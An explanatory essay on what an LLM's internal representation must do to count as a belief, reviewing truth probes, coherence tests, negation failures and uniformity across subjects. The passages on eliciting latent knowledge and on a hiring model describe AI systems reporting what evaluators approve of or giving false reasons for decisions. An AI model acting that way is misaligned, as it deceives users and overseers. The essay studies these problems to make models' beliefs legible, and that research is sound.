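# What an internal representation in a language model must do to count as a belief

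## Why a probe that predicts truth may not have found a belief

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Such models answer factual questions well enough that researchers have asked whether they hold beliefs about the world, and whether anyone could read those beliefs from the numbers inside the network. Researchers usually look for them with a probe, a small separate program that uses some of those numbers to predict whether the sentence the model has just processed is true. Some probes do this quite accurately, but they still may not have found beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for deciding whether they have.

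### From a sentence to a probe's verdict

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then updates these lists in a series of layers. Each layer computes a token's new list from its current list and those of the tokens before it, so the new list can carry information about the earlier text. The list computed at a given layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model uses only the final token's activation to assign a probability to every possible next token. Given "New Orleans is in", a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana". To produce longer text, software picks a probable token, adds it to the input and runs the model again.

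In pre-training, developers adjust a language model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next in existing text. In fine-tuning, they adjust the model further towards answers that human raters prefer. Neither phase directly rewards the model for storing information about whether a sentence is true. If the model does store this information, it does so because it helps with something else, such as predicting the next word.

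To train a probe to predict truth, researchers collect sentences they know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", and run each one through the model. They record the last word's activation at a chosen layer, since no earlier word's activation can carry information from the whole sentence. They usually choose a late layer, guessing that the model processes grammar and word meaning before truth. The probe receives only this activation and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe, leaving the language model unchanged, until this number is near 1 for true sentences and near 0 for false ones.

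Researchers then test the probe on sentences outside its training set. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell made this test harder by using a subject the probe hadn't been trained on. They assembled 6,084 statements on six subjects (animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions), trained probes on five and tested them on the sixth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the method on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta, and added statements about capitals. The best of ten probes in each test classified between 69 and 97 per cent of the statements correctly, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The highest score was for the statements about capitals, which overlapped heavily with the training sentences about cities.

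Herrmann and Levinstein use a toy case to illustrate what a successful probe might have found. Suppose an activation consisted of two numbers instead of many thousands, so that each sentence could be plotted as a dot on a sheet of paper. If the true sentences gathered on one side and the false ones on the other, an arrow drawn from the false dots to the true ones would be a truth direction. The probe's decoding rule, the fixed procedure that turns an activation into a verdict of true or false, would only have to measure how far along the arrow a dot lies. A real model might represent truth in a less tidy way, or not at all.

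### What the probe may have found instead

A probe can separate true sentences from false ones by detecting something other than truth. An image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand may learn to tell grass from sand, and will then call a cow on sand a camel. Levinstein and Herrmann think truth probes are especially prone to this kind of error. A probe learns to predict the researchers' labels, and researchers can label only sentences whose truth is settled, which excludes "We are morally responsible for our choices" and "France is hexagonal". Most of the true sentences that remain are also easy to verify online, present in textbooks and widely believed. A probe that detected whether most Westerners believe a sentence would therefore score about as well as one that detected whether it is true.

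Testing a probe on new sentences does little to expose the mistake if their truth or falsity is equally well established. Changing the subject helps somewhat, but textbook facts about inventions resemble textbook facts about animals in the respects that matter here. Better data can rule out some of the rival properties. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained hardly any negations, and when Levinstein and Herrmann added some, the probes failed on them. No data set can rule out all the rivals, because that would take sentences whose labels nobody can confirm, which are also the sentences on which a working probe would be most valuable.

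Even a probe that tracked truth everywhere might not report what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to a stock forecaster who relies entirely on an uncle's advice. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecaster predicts the opposite of whatever he says. The forecasts are accurate and based entirely on information from the uncle, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, since he keeps buying shares according to his own bad predictions. Similarly, a probe is trained to extract whatever information in the activation helps it predict truth, whether or not the model uses it. Solving this problem requires evidence about how the model computes its output, which a more varied set of sentences would not provide.

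### Whether a text predictor can believe anything

The discussion so far has assumed that a language model could have beliefs. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argued that a model taken by itself has none. On his account, someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking the model which words are likely to follow those words in human writing. The same holds for a prompt about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring, and for "Twinkle twinkle". The first answer is a fact about the world, the second a fact about a novel and the third barely a fact at all, but the model performs the same operation each time. Knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle twinkle" is not knowing that something is the case. Containing knowledge is not enough for belief either, since an encyclopaedia contains knowledge and nobody takes it to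 believe its entries. Shanahan concluded that the model's internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of what it predicts.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a system's goal does not determine how the system reaches it. An investor may care only about profit and still need beliefs about companies to make it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth, at least on some matters, as a by-product. Tracking the truth could likewise be a good way to predict text. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, add that the reasoning behind "just" would also let a reductionist deny that a model predicts words and say that it only crunches numbers. The kind of reasoning that leads people to prefer the description in terms of words may also support a description one level higher.

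This reply seems to refute the claim that a text predictor's mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth, but it leaves open whether they are. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that in some environments selection does not favour accurate beliefs, or any beliefs, and they regard it as a largely empirical question whether language models have beliefs. They also admit that they have not fully answered Shanahan's part of the sceptical case. He argues that nothing counts as a belief about the shared world unless its holder can revise it in the light of evidence from that world, and that a bare model has no access to such evidence.

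That second argument applies to less than it once did. In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denied having made any metaphysical claim that these systems cannot believe things. Shanahan's concern was when the word "belief" can be used without caveats, and it applies most naturally to creatures that can check the world for themselves. A simple chatbot cannot walk over to a pot and report whether it is full. On this view, the need for caution lessens as developers add image input, then the ability to fetch web pages and run code, and finally a body. Many systems in use in 2026 have all of these except a body. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, still describe an intense debate between those who credit the models with human-like cognitive capacities and those who see shallow pattern matching.

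### Why look inside the model

If the question is empirical, the natural place to look for evidence would be the methods that already work on people. To find out whether someone thinks P more likely than Q, an experimenter can offer a choice between a dollar if P and a dollar if Q. To find out a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, the experimenter can pay for forecasts according to the Brier score. A person who announces the number x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim turns out to be true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out to be false. If her real credence is p, she expects to receive

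1 − p(1 − x)² − (1 − p)x²

dollars, and this is largest when x equals p. With a credence of 0.7, an honest report earns her 79 cents on average by her own lights, and a claim of certainty earns her 70.

The method works because people want money. A language model cannot receive a payment, and Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that it would care about one. Asking the model directly is also unreliable. Models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, and a model's answer to a question about its beliefs need not come from inspecting its internal state. No wording of the question is neutral either, because the model responds to everything in the prompt.

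Despite these handicaps, researchers have one large advantage. They can read every activation and parameter, change a number while the model runs and see what happens to the output, and restart the model from the same state as often as they like. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, perhaps with some level of confidence, and that the model uses, along with other information, to determine what it writes. They also have a practical motive. A model that interviews job candidates might reject someone because of race but give an unrelated, respectable reason. Reading its internal state might reveal the real reason when its text would not.

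Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out a precedent for this choice in philosophy. In the 1970s Donald Davidson and David Lewis both asked how an interpreter who starts from scratch could work out what a person believes. Davidson let the interpreter use only facts about behaviour, while Lewis allowed all the physical facts. Research with probes is closer to Lewis's approach. Herrmann and Levinstein do not claim that belief itself requires a particular internal state, and they grant that many accounts of belief do not require one. They look for one because of the evidence available for language models.

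Part of that reasoning is out of date. In 2024 they could describe the behaviour of language models as "quite limited", with no long-term planning and no robust way of affecting the world. Models now work as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, and Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer degrees of belief from the decisions that current models make. Because behaviour is now better evidence, the case for looking inside a model depends more on the risk that its output misleads and on the fact that its internals can be inspected. However, only people who have a model's parameters can inspect its internals, and the developers of the leading commercial models do not release those parameters.

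### The form of the 2024 proposal

Herrmann and Levinstein have two aims for any internal state that is to count as a belief. The state should play a belief's role in the working of the model, and attributing it should be useful to the people who are trying to understand the model. These can come apart. A state might do everything that a belief does and still be impossible for anyone to measure or interpret, and Herrmann and Levinstein would not count it. They arrive at four standards:

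- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs fit together under negation, logical combination and rephrasing.
- Uniformity: one decoding rule works across different subject matters.
- Use: the model relies on the representation to produce its output, in the way appropriate to a belief.

Use is on the list because beliefs guide action, both in everyday psychology and in decision theory. Accuracy and coherence are on it because a model's beliefs, if it has any, ought to help explain why it performs so well. Uniformity is mainly for the interpreter's benefit, since a decoding rule that worked only for sentences about cities would not show what a model believes about a job candidate.

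Herrmann and Levinstein call a state a belief-like representation if it meets the four standards to a sufficient degree, but they do not say what degree is sufficient or how to weigh the standards against each other. Each standard is a matter of degree, and the better a state does on them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief. Two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a representation qualifies, for instance if it is accurate and the model uses it, but a probe can decode it in only half the topics tested. Some looseness is reasonable, since human beliefs are not perfectly coherent either, but it makes the standards better suited to comparing candidates than to settling whether a given model has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein also accept that there may be no state in any model that meets the standards, in which case they think talk of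 belief would be much less helpful.

The proposal covers only the parts of belief that involve tracking truth and guiding action. It leaves out whether a model's words refer to anything, how symbols learned from text alone could acquire meaning, and whether a model intends to communicate. A sceptic who cares about those questions could accept that a representation meets all four standards and still not call it a belief.

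Chalmers offers another way to keep such disputes from blocking the research. *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes language models as having quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that Paris is in France if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer that Paris is in France, whether or not it also has a real belief. In the earlier paper, Chalmers similarly uses "generalized propositional attitudes", a category broad enough to cover a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. Quasi-belief depends only on behaviour, whereas a belief-like representation is a state inside the model that someone can locate and decode. A model that reached its consistent answers by many unconnected internal routes could therefore have many quasi-beliefs and no belief-like representation.

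## Accuracy and coherence: are the decoded beliefs true, and do they fit together?

Researchers can test accuracy and coherence without knowing how a model produces its output. They need a probe and a list of sentences, and to test accuracy they must also know which sentences are true. Researchers have also trained probes using either standard alone, and those early attempts show how well a probe can score without detecting truth.

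### Truth on questions the model should know

If a probe returns only verdicts of true or false, researchers can test its accuracy by counting the correct ones. If it returns probabilities, Herrmann and Levinstein ask for a score that rewards honest forecasts, such as the Brier score. When the probe gives a sentence probability x, the penalty is (1 − x)² if the sentence is true and x² if it is false. The Brier score is the average of these penalties. A perfect probe scores 0, a probe that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, and a probe that is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

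The accuracy standard has a precedent in the principle of charity, from the philosophy of interpretation. Davidson argued that someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language has to start by assuming that the speaker's beliefs are largely true, since otherwise nothing would connect the speaker's words with the world. The interpreter starts with simple questions, such as whether it is raining, before moving to harder ones, such as monetary policy. For a language model, the right questions to start with have settled answers that the training text should have taught it. The test therefore depends on a prior judgement about what the model has learned. Without that judgement, a wrong verdict could come from either the probe's error or the model's ignorance.

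Lewis's version of the principle requires beliefs to be reasonable rather than true. He thought an interpreter should attribute even false beliefs to a person if anyone with the same evidence and training would have formed them. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this standard may be more appealing in theory, since someone could fill a model's training text with falsehoods and the resulting beliefs would be terrible but reasonable. They choose truth for practical reasons. It is hard to say which falsehoods a system ought to believe after being trained on most of the good text on the internet, and true beliefs explain a model's success better than merely reasonable ones do. They allow that reasonableness might be the better test for models trained on specially curated or synthetic text.

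### Rules for fitting together

Coherence compares a probe's outputs with each other instead of with the facts. Where the outputs are credences, they should obey the axioms of probability. For a sentence and its negation, this means

P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

The probability of "A and B" must not exceed the probability of A or the probability of B. Sentences that describe the same situation, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", should receive the same probability. Herrmann and Levinstein also require the decoding rule to keep working when sentences are combined. For example, if it works on "Paris is in France" and on "Proust was a French author", it should work on the two joined by "and".

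Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.8 to "Paris is not in France". These outputs are incoherent because they sum to 1.7 instead of 1. Their Brier penalties are 0.01 and 0.64, with a mean of 0.325, but a researcher who tested only the affirmative sentence would have seen nothing wrong. Now suppose another probe gives 0.1 to the affirmative sentence and 0.9 to the negation. Its outputs are coherent because they sum to 1, but both are badly wrong, and the mean penalty is 0.81.

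The two standards are nevertheless connected. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved that for any credences that break the axioms, some other credences obey them and have a lower Brier penalty whatever the facts are. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) applies this result to language models. In the example, replacing 0.9 and 0.8 with 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the mean penalty from 0.325 to about 0.20 if Paris is in France, and from 0.425 to about 0.30 if it is not. Incoherent credences are therefore always less accurate than some coherent alternative, though coherent credences can still be inaccurate.

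### What happened when researchers added "not"

Azaria and Mitchell trained their probes only for accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann built a version of these probes for LLaMA 30b, using activations from the final layer and from layers 52 and 56. They then negated some of the statements about science and companies, for example changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Roughly half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

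The probes classified 81 to 83 per cent of the original science statements correctly, but only 37 to 41 per cent of the negated ones. For statements about companies, accuracy fell from 72–77 per cent to 43–56 per cent. A probe that ignored the word "not" would give each negated statement the same verdict as the original, and so would score about 18 per cent on the science negations. The actual science scores lie between that figure and the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which suggests that adding "not" changed the verdict much less often than it should have.

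Levinstein and Herrmann next made the task easier by training new probes on all the original statements, including those whose negations were in the test, and on 550 labelled negations about companies. Accuracy on the science negations rose only to 53–60 per cent. When they instead added the science negations to the training data and tested on the company negations, accuracy was 57–63 per cent.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether the probes caused the 2023 failures on negated statements, and proposes that the choice of language model matters more. Later probes on the middle layers of other models do generalize to negations, so the 2023 figures are poor evidence about language models in general. They are better evidence that accuracy on one set of statements is not enough to show that a probe detects truth, because the 2023 probes did reasonably well on the original statements.

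### Training a probe on coherence alone

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to train a probe without labeling sentences as true or false. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a coherent probe should assign probabilities to the two that sum to 1, even though nobody knows which is correct. A method that relies on this rule can therefore use sentences whose truth is unknown.

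Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, starts from pairs made up of a sentence and its negation. Let p⁺ be the probe's output for the affirmative sentence and p⁻ its output for the negated one. Training adjusts the probe to make the following quantity, its loss, as small as possible on average:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The squared difference is zero when the outputs sum to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the squared minimum penalises this by adding 0.25 to the loss.

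A probe that outputs 0.9 for a statement and 0.1 for its negation has a loss of 0.01, and so does one that outputs 0.1 and 0.9. Training therefore does not favour a probe that is right about everything over one that is wrong about everything, and someone has to decide afterwards which end of the scale means "true". The loss is also lower for more extreme outputs, however confident the model is. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. At best, such a probe could identify which sentences a model believes, but not how strongly it believes them.

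Burns and colleagues reported accuracy often above 80 per cent, and slightly higher than that of the models' own answers. The highest accuracy for a single model was 84.8 per cent. GPT-J, the only model they tested with the same general design as LLaMA, reached 62.1 per cent.

Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b with their plain sentences and negations. The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent because the probes had learned to detect the word "not". At the final layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, and at layer 56 the averages were 0.990 and 0.012. A negation detector satisfies the negation rule almost perfectly, but it is right only about half the time because about half of the affirmative sentences are true.

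Burns and colleagues had anticipated this problem and rescaled the activations of affirmative and negated sentences separately to hide the grammatical difference. Levinstein and Herrmann did the same without success, though they think a better correction probably exists. A better correction would not remove the underlying difficulty. As Schouten, Bloem and colleagues recount in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any probe of this kind, there is an arbitrary other probe with an identical loss.

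### A property that could pass both tests

Requiring accuracy and coherence together would exclude both of these failures, since the negation detector is inaccurate and Azaria and Mitchell's probes are incoherent. It would still not isolate truth. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a probe that detects whether a sentence is true and widely believed. Like a probe for what most Westerners believe, it would pass the accuracy test. As for coherence, let W stand for "x is widely believed". Any probability function satisfies

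P(x and W) + P(not x, or not W) = 1,

because the second statement is the negation of the first. A probe that gave the first probability for x and the second for its negation would obey the negation rule on every pair.

This example is weaker than it looks, because the probe would have to treat affirmative and negated sentences differently. If it instead measured whether each sentence was both true and widely believed, it would give low values to both an obscure truth and its negation, and the two would sum to nearly 0 rather than 1. Coherence tests need no labels, so researchers could look for this failure on obscure sentences.

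Herrmann and Levinstein mention another property that no such test could expose, which is being true in some possible world other than ours. That world could match ours on every question researchers can settle and differ on, say, whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. A probe that tracked truth there would answer every labelled question correctly, and it would be coherent on every combination of sentences because a possible world contains no contradictions. A model seems unlikely to represent exactly this. A more realistic worry is that it represents the outlook of some source, such as the scientific community, which is fairly consistent and agrees with the facts wherever researchers can check.

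A theorem from 2026 makes a neighbouring problem exact. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including on matters its developers cannot check. An evaluator rewards the answers it judges to be correct. The theorem assumes that

- the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations;
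- the training procedure is indifferent between all systems that perform optimally in training.

The procedure may then produce a system that gives answers the evaluator would approve of instead of honest answers. Suppose an engineer correctly labels pieces of code as working or faulty. A system trained on those labels might learn to predict whether code works, or to predict what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only when a fault is too subtle for the engineer to notice. The framework also assumes that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, and that the system is not mistaken about what it observes.

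The theorem does not prove the corresponding claim about probes, because it concerns feedback on a system's answers, whereas training a probe leaves the language model unchanged. It also shows only that the bad outcome is possible, and it does not cover a procedure that has some way of favouring honest systems. Still, the parallel is close, with the researchers' labels in place of the evaluator's feedback. Friedl and colleagues also show, under further assumptions, that if the evaluator makes mistakes a system can learn to predict, every optimal system will imitate the evaluator. Labels for probes can contain such mistakes. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's science statements include the claim that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true.

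### Whether a language model ought to be coherent

Text on the internet contradicts itself, so a model that learned it faithfully might be expected to contain the same contradictions. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains none. Hofweber and colleagues accept this objection for models that have had only pre-training. In their view, a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. For example, someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, unlike someone who only imagines it. They hold that a pre-trained model's internal states can be judged only by how well they predict text, so these states are not beliefs. No norm of coherence applies to them, and contradictions among them don't make the model irrational.

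If fine-tuning rewards truthful answers, truth can become part of the internal states' purpose, and Joyce's argument then gives a reason why they should be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters can reward only what they believe is true, so the connection with truth may be looser than the argument needs. They also point out that when a fine-tuned model is incoherent, it is hard to tell whether it has failed to meet the norm of coherence or has accurately learned contradictory training text.

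Herrmann and Levinstein can avoid most of this dispute because they use coherence as a condition for attributing beliefs and don't have to claim that a model ought to be coherent. If a pre-trained model used an accurate and coherent representation, they could count that representation as belief-like, whereas Hofweber and colleagues would not call it a belief. The point about contradictory text still matters to Herrmann and Levinstein because it gives them a reason to expect less coherence than they hope for.

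Hofweber and colleagues suggest measuring a model's credence in p by asking it "Is it the case that p?" and dividing the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and dissent. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the credence is 0.75. This definition doesn't force the credences in p and not-p to sum to 1, as the negation rule requires, so researchers can check whether they do. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports a similar check. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, violated the negation rule by 0.293 when the probability came from the first token of its answer, and by 0.122 when the model stated a probability in words. Jev, a system that supplies probabilities as part of its normal output, violated it by 0.064. The difference between the two Qwen figures suggests that some apparent incoherence may come from the method of reading credences rather than from the model,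 a concern that also applies to work with probes.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) looked for coherence in the activations of 12 models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. They used probes that sort statements into true, false and neither, and tested them on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. For each pair of statements, P and x, they checked whether the probes' outputs for P, for x and for "Given x, P" could all come from one coherent set of probabilities. At most 0.21 per cent of pairs passed exactly, but the corrections needed were typically small, with medians of 0.015 per probability for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words. This is fairly good evidence of approximate coherence, but the labels for the "Given x, P" sentences came from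 the same logic that defined coherence in the test, so some of the agreement may be due to the probes' training.

### Beliefs that change with the context

These rules all concern a single moment. People also expect beliefs to persist from day to day and to change for good reasons. On the standard Bayesian account, someone who learns only E should set her new credence in A to her old credence in A given E. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must meet any such condition. Philosophers disagree more about rules for changing beliefs than about coherence at a moment, and in 2024 there were no developed methods for tracking a model's beliefs over time with probes. Hofweber and colleagues think the Bayesian rule does not yet apply, because it is unclear what would count as a language model's evidence.

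Schouten and colleagues tested how earlier text in the prompt affects a probe's output. Using versions of Llama2 and OLMo, two families of open models, they put a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water" before a hypothesis such as "The children are wet". Relevant premises generally shifted the probe's output in the right direction. On school science questions, one probe for the smaller Llama2 model gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 without a premise, 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one.

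Irrelevant text also changed the probes' outputs. When the researchers replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated sentence, the outputs of probes trained without premises moved 0.7 to 1.2 times as far as they had for the relevant premise. For probes trained with premises, the ratio was between 0.4 and 0.8. A belief that the children are wet should not depend on a string of random characters, so either the model's representation is unstable or the probes are detecting something besides belief. Training the probes with premises reduced the effect, which suggests that the probes are at least part of the problem.

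Dies and colleagues scored the stability of each statement that a model believes according to the probe. The score is the share of other statements, among those the model does not reject, that leave the believed statement's probability above a threshold for belief. The typical score was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. They then had a simulated user repeatedly disagree with the model, and compared beliefs that were equally probable but differed in stability. The less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, although the result was statistically clear in only 11. A high score is not always a good sign, because a false belief that survived all counterevidence would also get one.

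Unfamiliar material seems especially disruptive. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, prompted 21 models with 100 statements that were neither true nor false and then asked about a true one. Some statements were about well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, and others were about invented places such as Norminsk. The invented statements generally disrupted the models' answers more, and models often stopped endorsing more than half of the truths they had previously accepted.

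The largest recorded shifts are in what models say about contested questions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, found that GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases after debating moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2 per cent of political questions after reading long texts. GPT-5 changed its position in only 1.7 per cent of cases after doing its own web research on political topics. The study measured answers, and a model might change its answer to suit the conversation while its internal representation stayed the same. To find out whether the representation also changed, researchers would need a probe that works on moral and political sentences. They could train one without labels, but they could not test its accuracy on sentences whose truth is not settled.

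## Uniformity: does one decoding rule work for every subject?

To learn what a model believes about contested questions, researchers have to test a probe on settled subjects and then assume that it works the same way on contested ones. The uniformity standard makes this assumption a requirement, so one decoding rule must work across different subjects.

### One shared direction, two directions or a flipped one

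Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate uniformity with their toy case of sentences as dots on a sheet of paper. Suppose true sentences about cities lie on the right and false ones on the left, and sentences about plants do the same. The rule "right means true" then works for both subjects, and uniformity is high. If true sentences about plants instead lie at the top and false ones at the bottom, the two truth directions are at right angles, and the rule for cities does no better than chance on plants, with an AUROC of 0.5.

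In a third case, the plant sentences also separate from left to right, but the true ones are on the left. The rule for cities ranks every false plant sentence above every true one, so its AUROC is 0. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as a different decoding rule, even though the model stores truth along the same line. An interpreter would have to find out which end of the line holds the true sentences for each new subject. Researchers compare directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the shared direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for the flipped one.

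Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because it mainly serves the interpreter. How much uniformity researchers find also depends on their methods. The toy case assumes a simple probe that uses one straight line at one layer, but a better theory of the model might allow a more complicated rule. For example, Marks and Tegmark found that probes work better at later layers when sentences are logically more complex, as one would expect if a model evaluates "A" and "B" before "A and B". A rule that used different layers for different sentence structures could still count as uniform. The rule can't be arbitrarily complicated, though, because one with a separate clause for every subject would work only on subjects researchers had already checked.

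### From simple sentences to logic, counting and arithmetic

The evidence for uniformity is strongest when the test sentences resemble the training sentences. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* tests whether probes trained on affirmative statements also work on their negations, across eight Llama models and six subjects. The probes transferred on none of the subjects in the two smallest Llama 2 models, four in the mid-sized models, five in Llama 3.1 70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. More capable models therefore seem to represent truth more consistently. However, any AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, counted as success, so even weak transfer qualified.

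The same researchers trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on simple statements, affirmative and negated. These probes transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", and to exam and trivia questions followed by an answer. On the exam questions, they generally ranked answers better than probes trained on such questions did, which is good evidence that they had learned something general. They were less effective at filtering out wrong answers. The model answered each trivia question 20 times, and 55.3 per cent of its answers were right. One probe classified 80.3 per cent of the answers as true, and 64.1 per cent of those were right, so it accepted about 93 per cent of the right answers but also about 65 per cent of the wrong ones.

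In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation of why probes trained on affirmative statements so often fail on negations. On their account, truth occupies a two-dimensional part of the activation space. One direction, G, points towards truth for every sentence, and another, P, reverses when the sentence is negated. The activation for a sentence is roughly

average + τG + τpP,

where τ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. True and false affirmative sentences therefore differ along G + P, while negated ones differ along G − P. A probe that has learned G + P separates the negated sentences by an amount proportional to

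(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|².

If G is longer than P, the probe transfers to negations. If they are equally long, it does no better than chance on negations, and if P is longer, it classifies true negations as false and false ones as true.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found all three situations in a single model. They tested four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and reported most fully on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on other sentences of that kind. On negated sentences, its AUROC was close to 0 at layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers. The relative strength of the two directions changed over the same layers. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation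 related to truth and G for about 10 per cent. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33 per cent, and by layer 16 G accounted for more than P, whose share was falling.

Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12. Poulis and colleagues therefore read the two-dimensional structure as a transitional stage in processing rather than a lasting feature of how the model represents truth. The early layers may encode the association between "Paris" and "France" before the model has processed "not", which would produce this reversal. The choice of layer may also explain some of the mixed results in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, which probed the Llama 3.1 8B models at layers 12 and 13.

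Negation was only one of nine tasks that Poulis and colleagues graded by difficulty. The others included

- joining two facts about cities with "and";
- counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list;
- equations with one, two or three arithmetic operations.

At layer 25, probes trained on the simplest sentences about cities worked well on negations and conjunctions, but much less well on counting. Lists of two cities were an exception, probably because the model can check both cities without counting. A probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information that distinguished true from false counts, but the rule learned from shorter lists did not capture it. Probes trained on one-step equations transferred very well to simple facts, with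 an average AUROC of 0.96, but poorly to longer equations.

The truth directions also depended on the wording around a sentence. When simple factual sentences followed the question "Is the following correct?", their truth directions were almost perpendicular to those for the same sentences presented alone.

These results count against a single direction that works across all layers, tasks and prompts. They are weaker evidence about beliefs, because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could do the counting and the longer sums. If a model cannot work out whether an equation is correct, it may have no belief for the probe to find. The harder sentences were also longer, which could have affected the probes.

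A fixed direction can be very robust across simple factual statements. *Social Priors* (2026) reports a truth direction fitted once to Qwen3-32B by Bürger's method and applied unchanged inside 15 models. Its AUROC on 200 new statements was between 0.94 and 1.00. But when the cut-off was strict enough to hold the false-positive rate to 1 per cent, the median true-positive rate was 50 per cent.

### Whether a sentence is true and whether an answer is right

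Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a more negative conclusion using seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. They had a model answer each question and another model mark the answer right or wrong, then trained a probe to predict the mark from the first model's activation at the end of the answer. Probes transferred between three sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed between subjects such as biology and mathematics. Training on six of the sets did not produce a good probe for the seventh, and neither did the best combination of the directions learned from each of the six separately.

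These probes have a different target from those that judge a sentence the model reads. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia and answers accordingly. A probe for the model's beliefs should classify "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, while a probe for correct answers should classify it as wrong. The second probe has to detect some sign that the model is likely to be mistaken, such as uncertainty or an unfamiliar topic, and those signs could easily differ between biology and arithmetic. A model might therefore represent its beliefs uniformly across subjects without having a uniform sign of its errors. This distinction also makes the trivia filter harder to judge, since the model may have believed some of the wrong answers the filter accepted.

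The word "orthogonal" in the title also overstates the geometry. Azizian and colleagues call directions nearly orthogonal when their cosine similarity is below 0.5, which allows an angle as small as 60 degrees. Their main model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Directions with a cosine just below 0.5 would therefore be much more similar than random ones.

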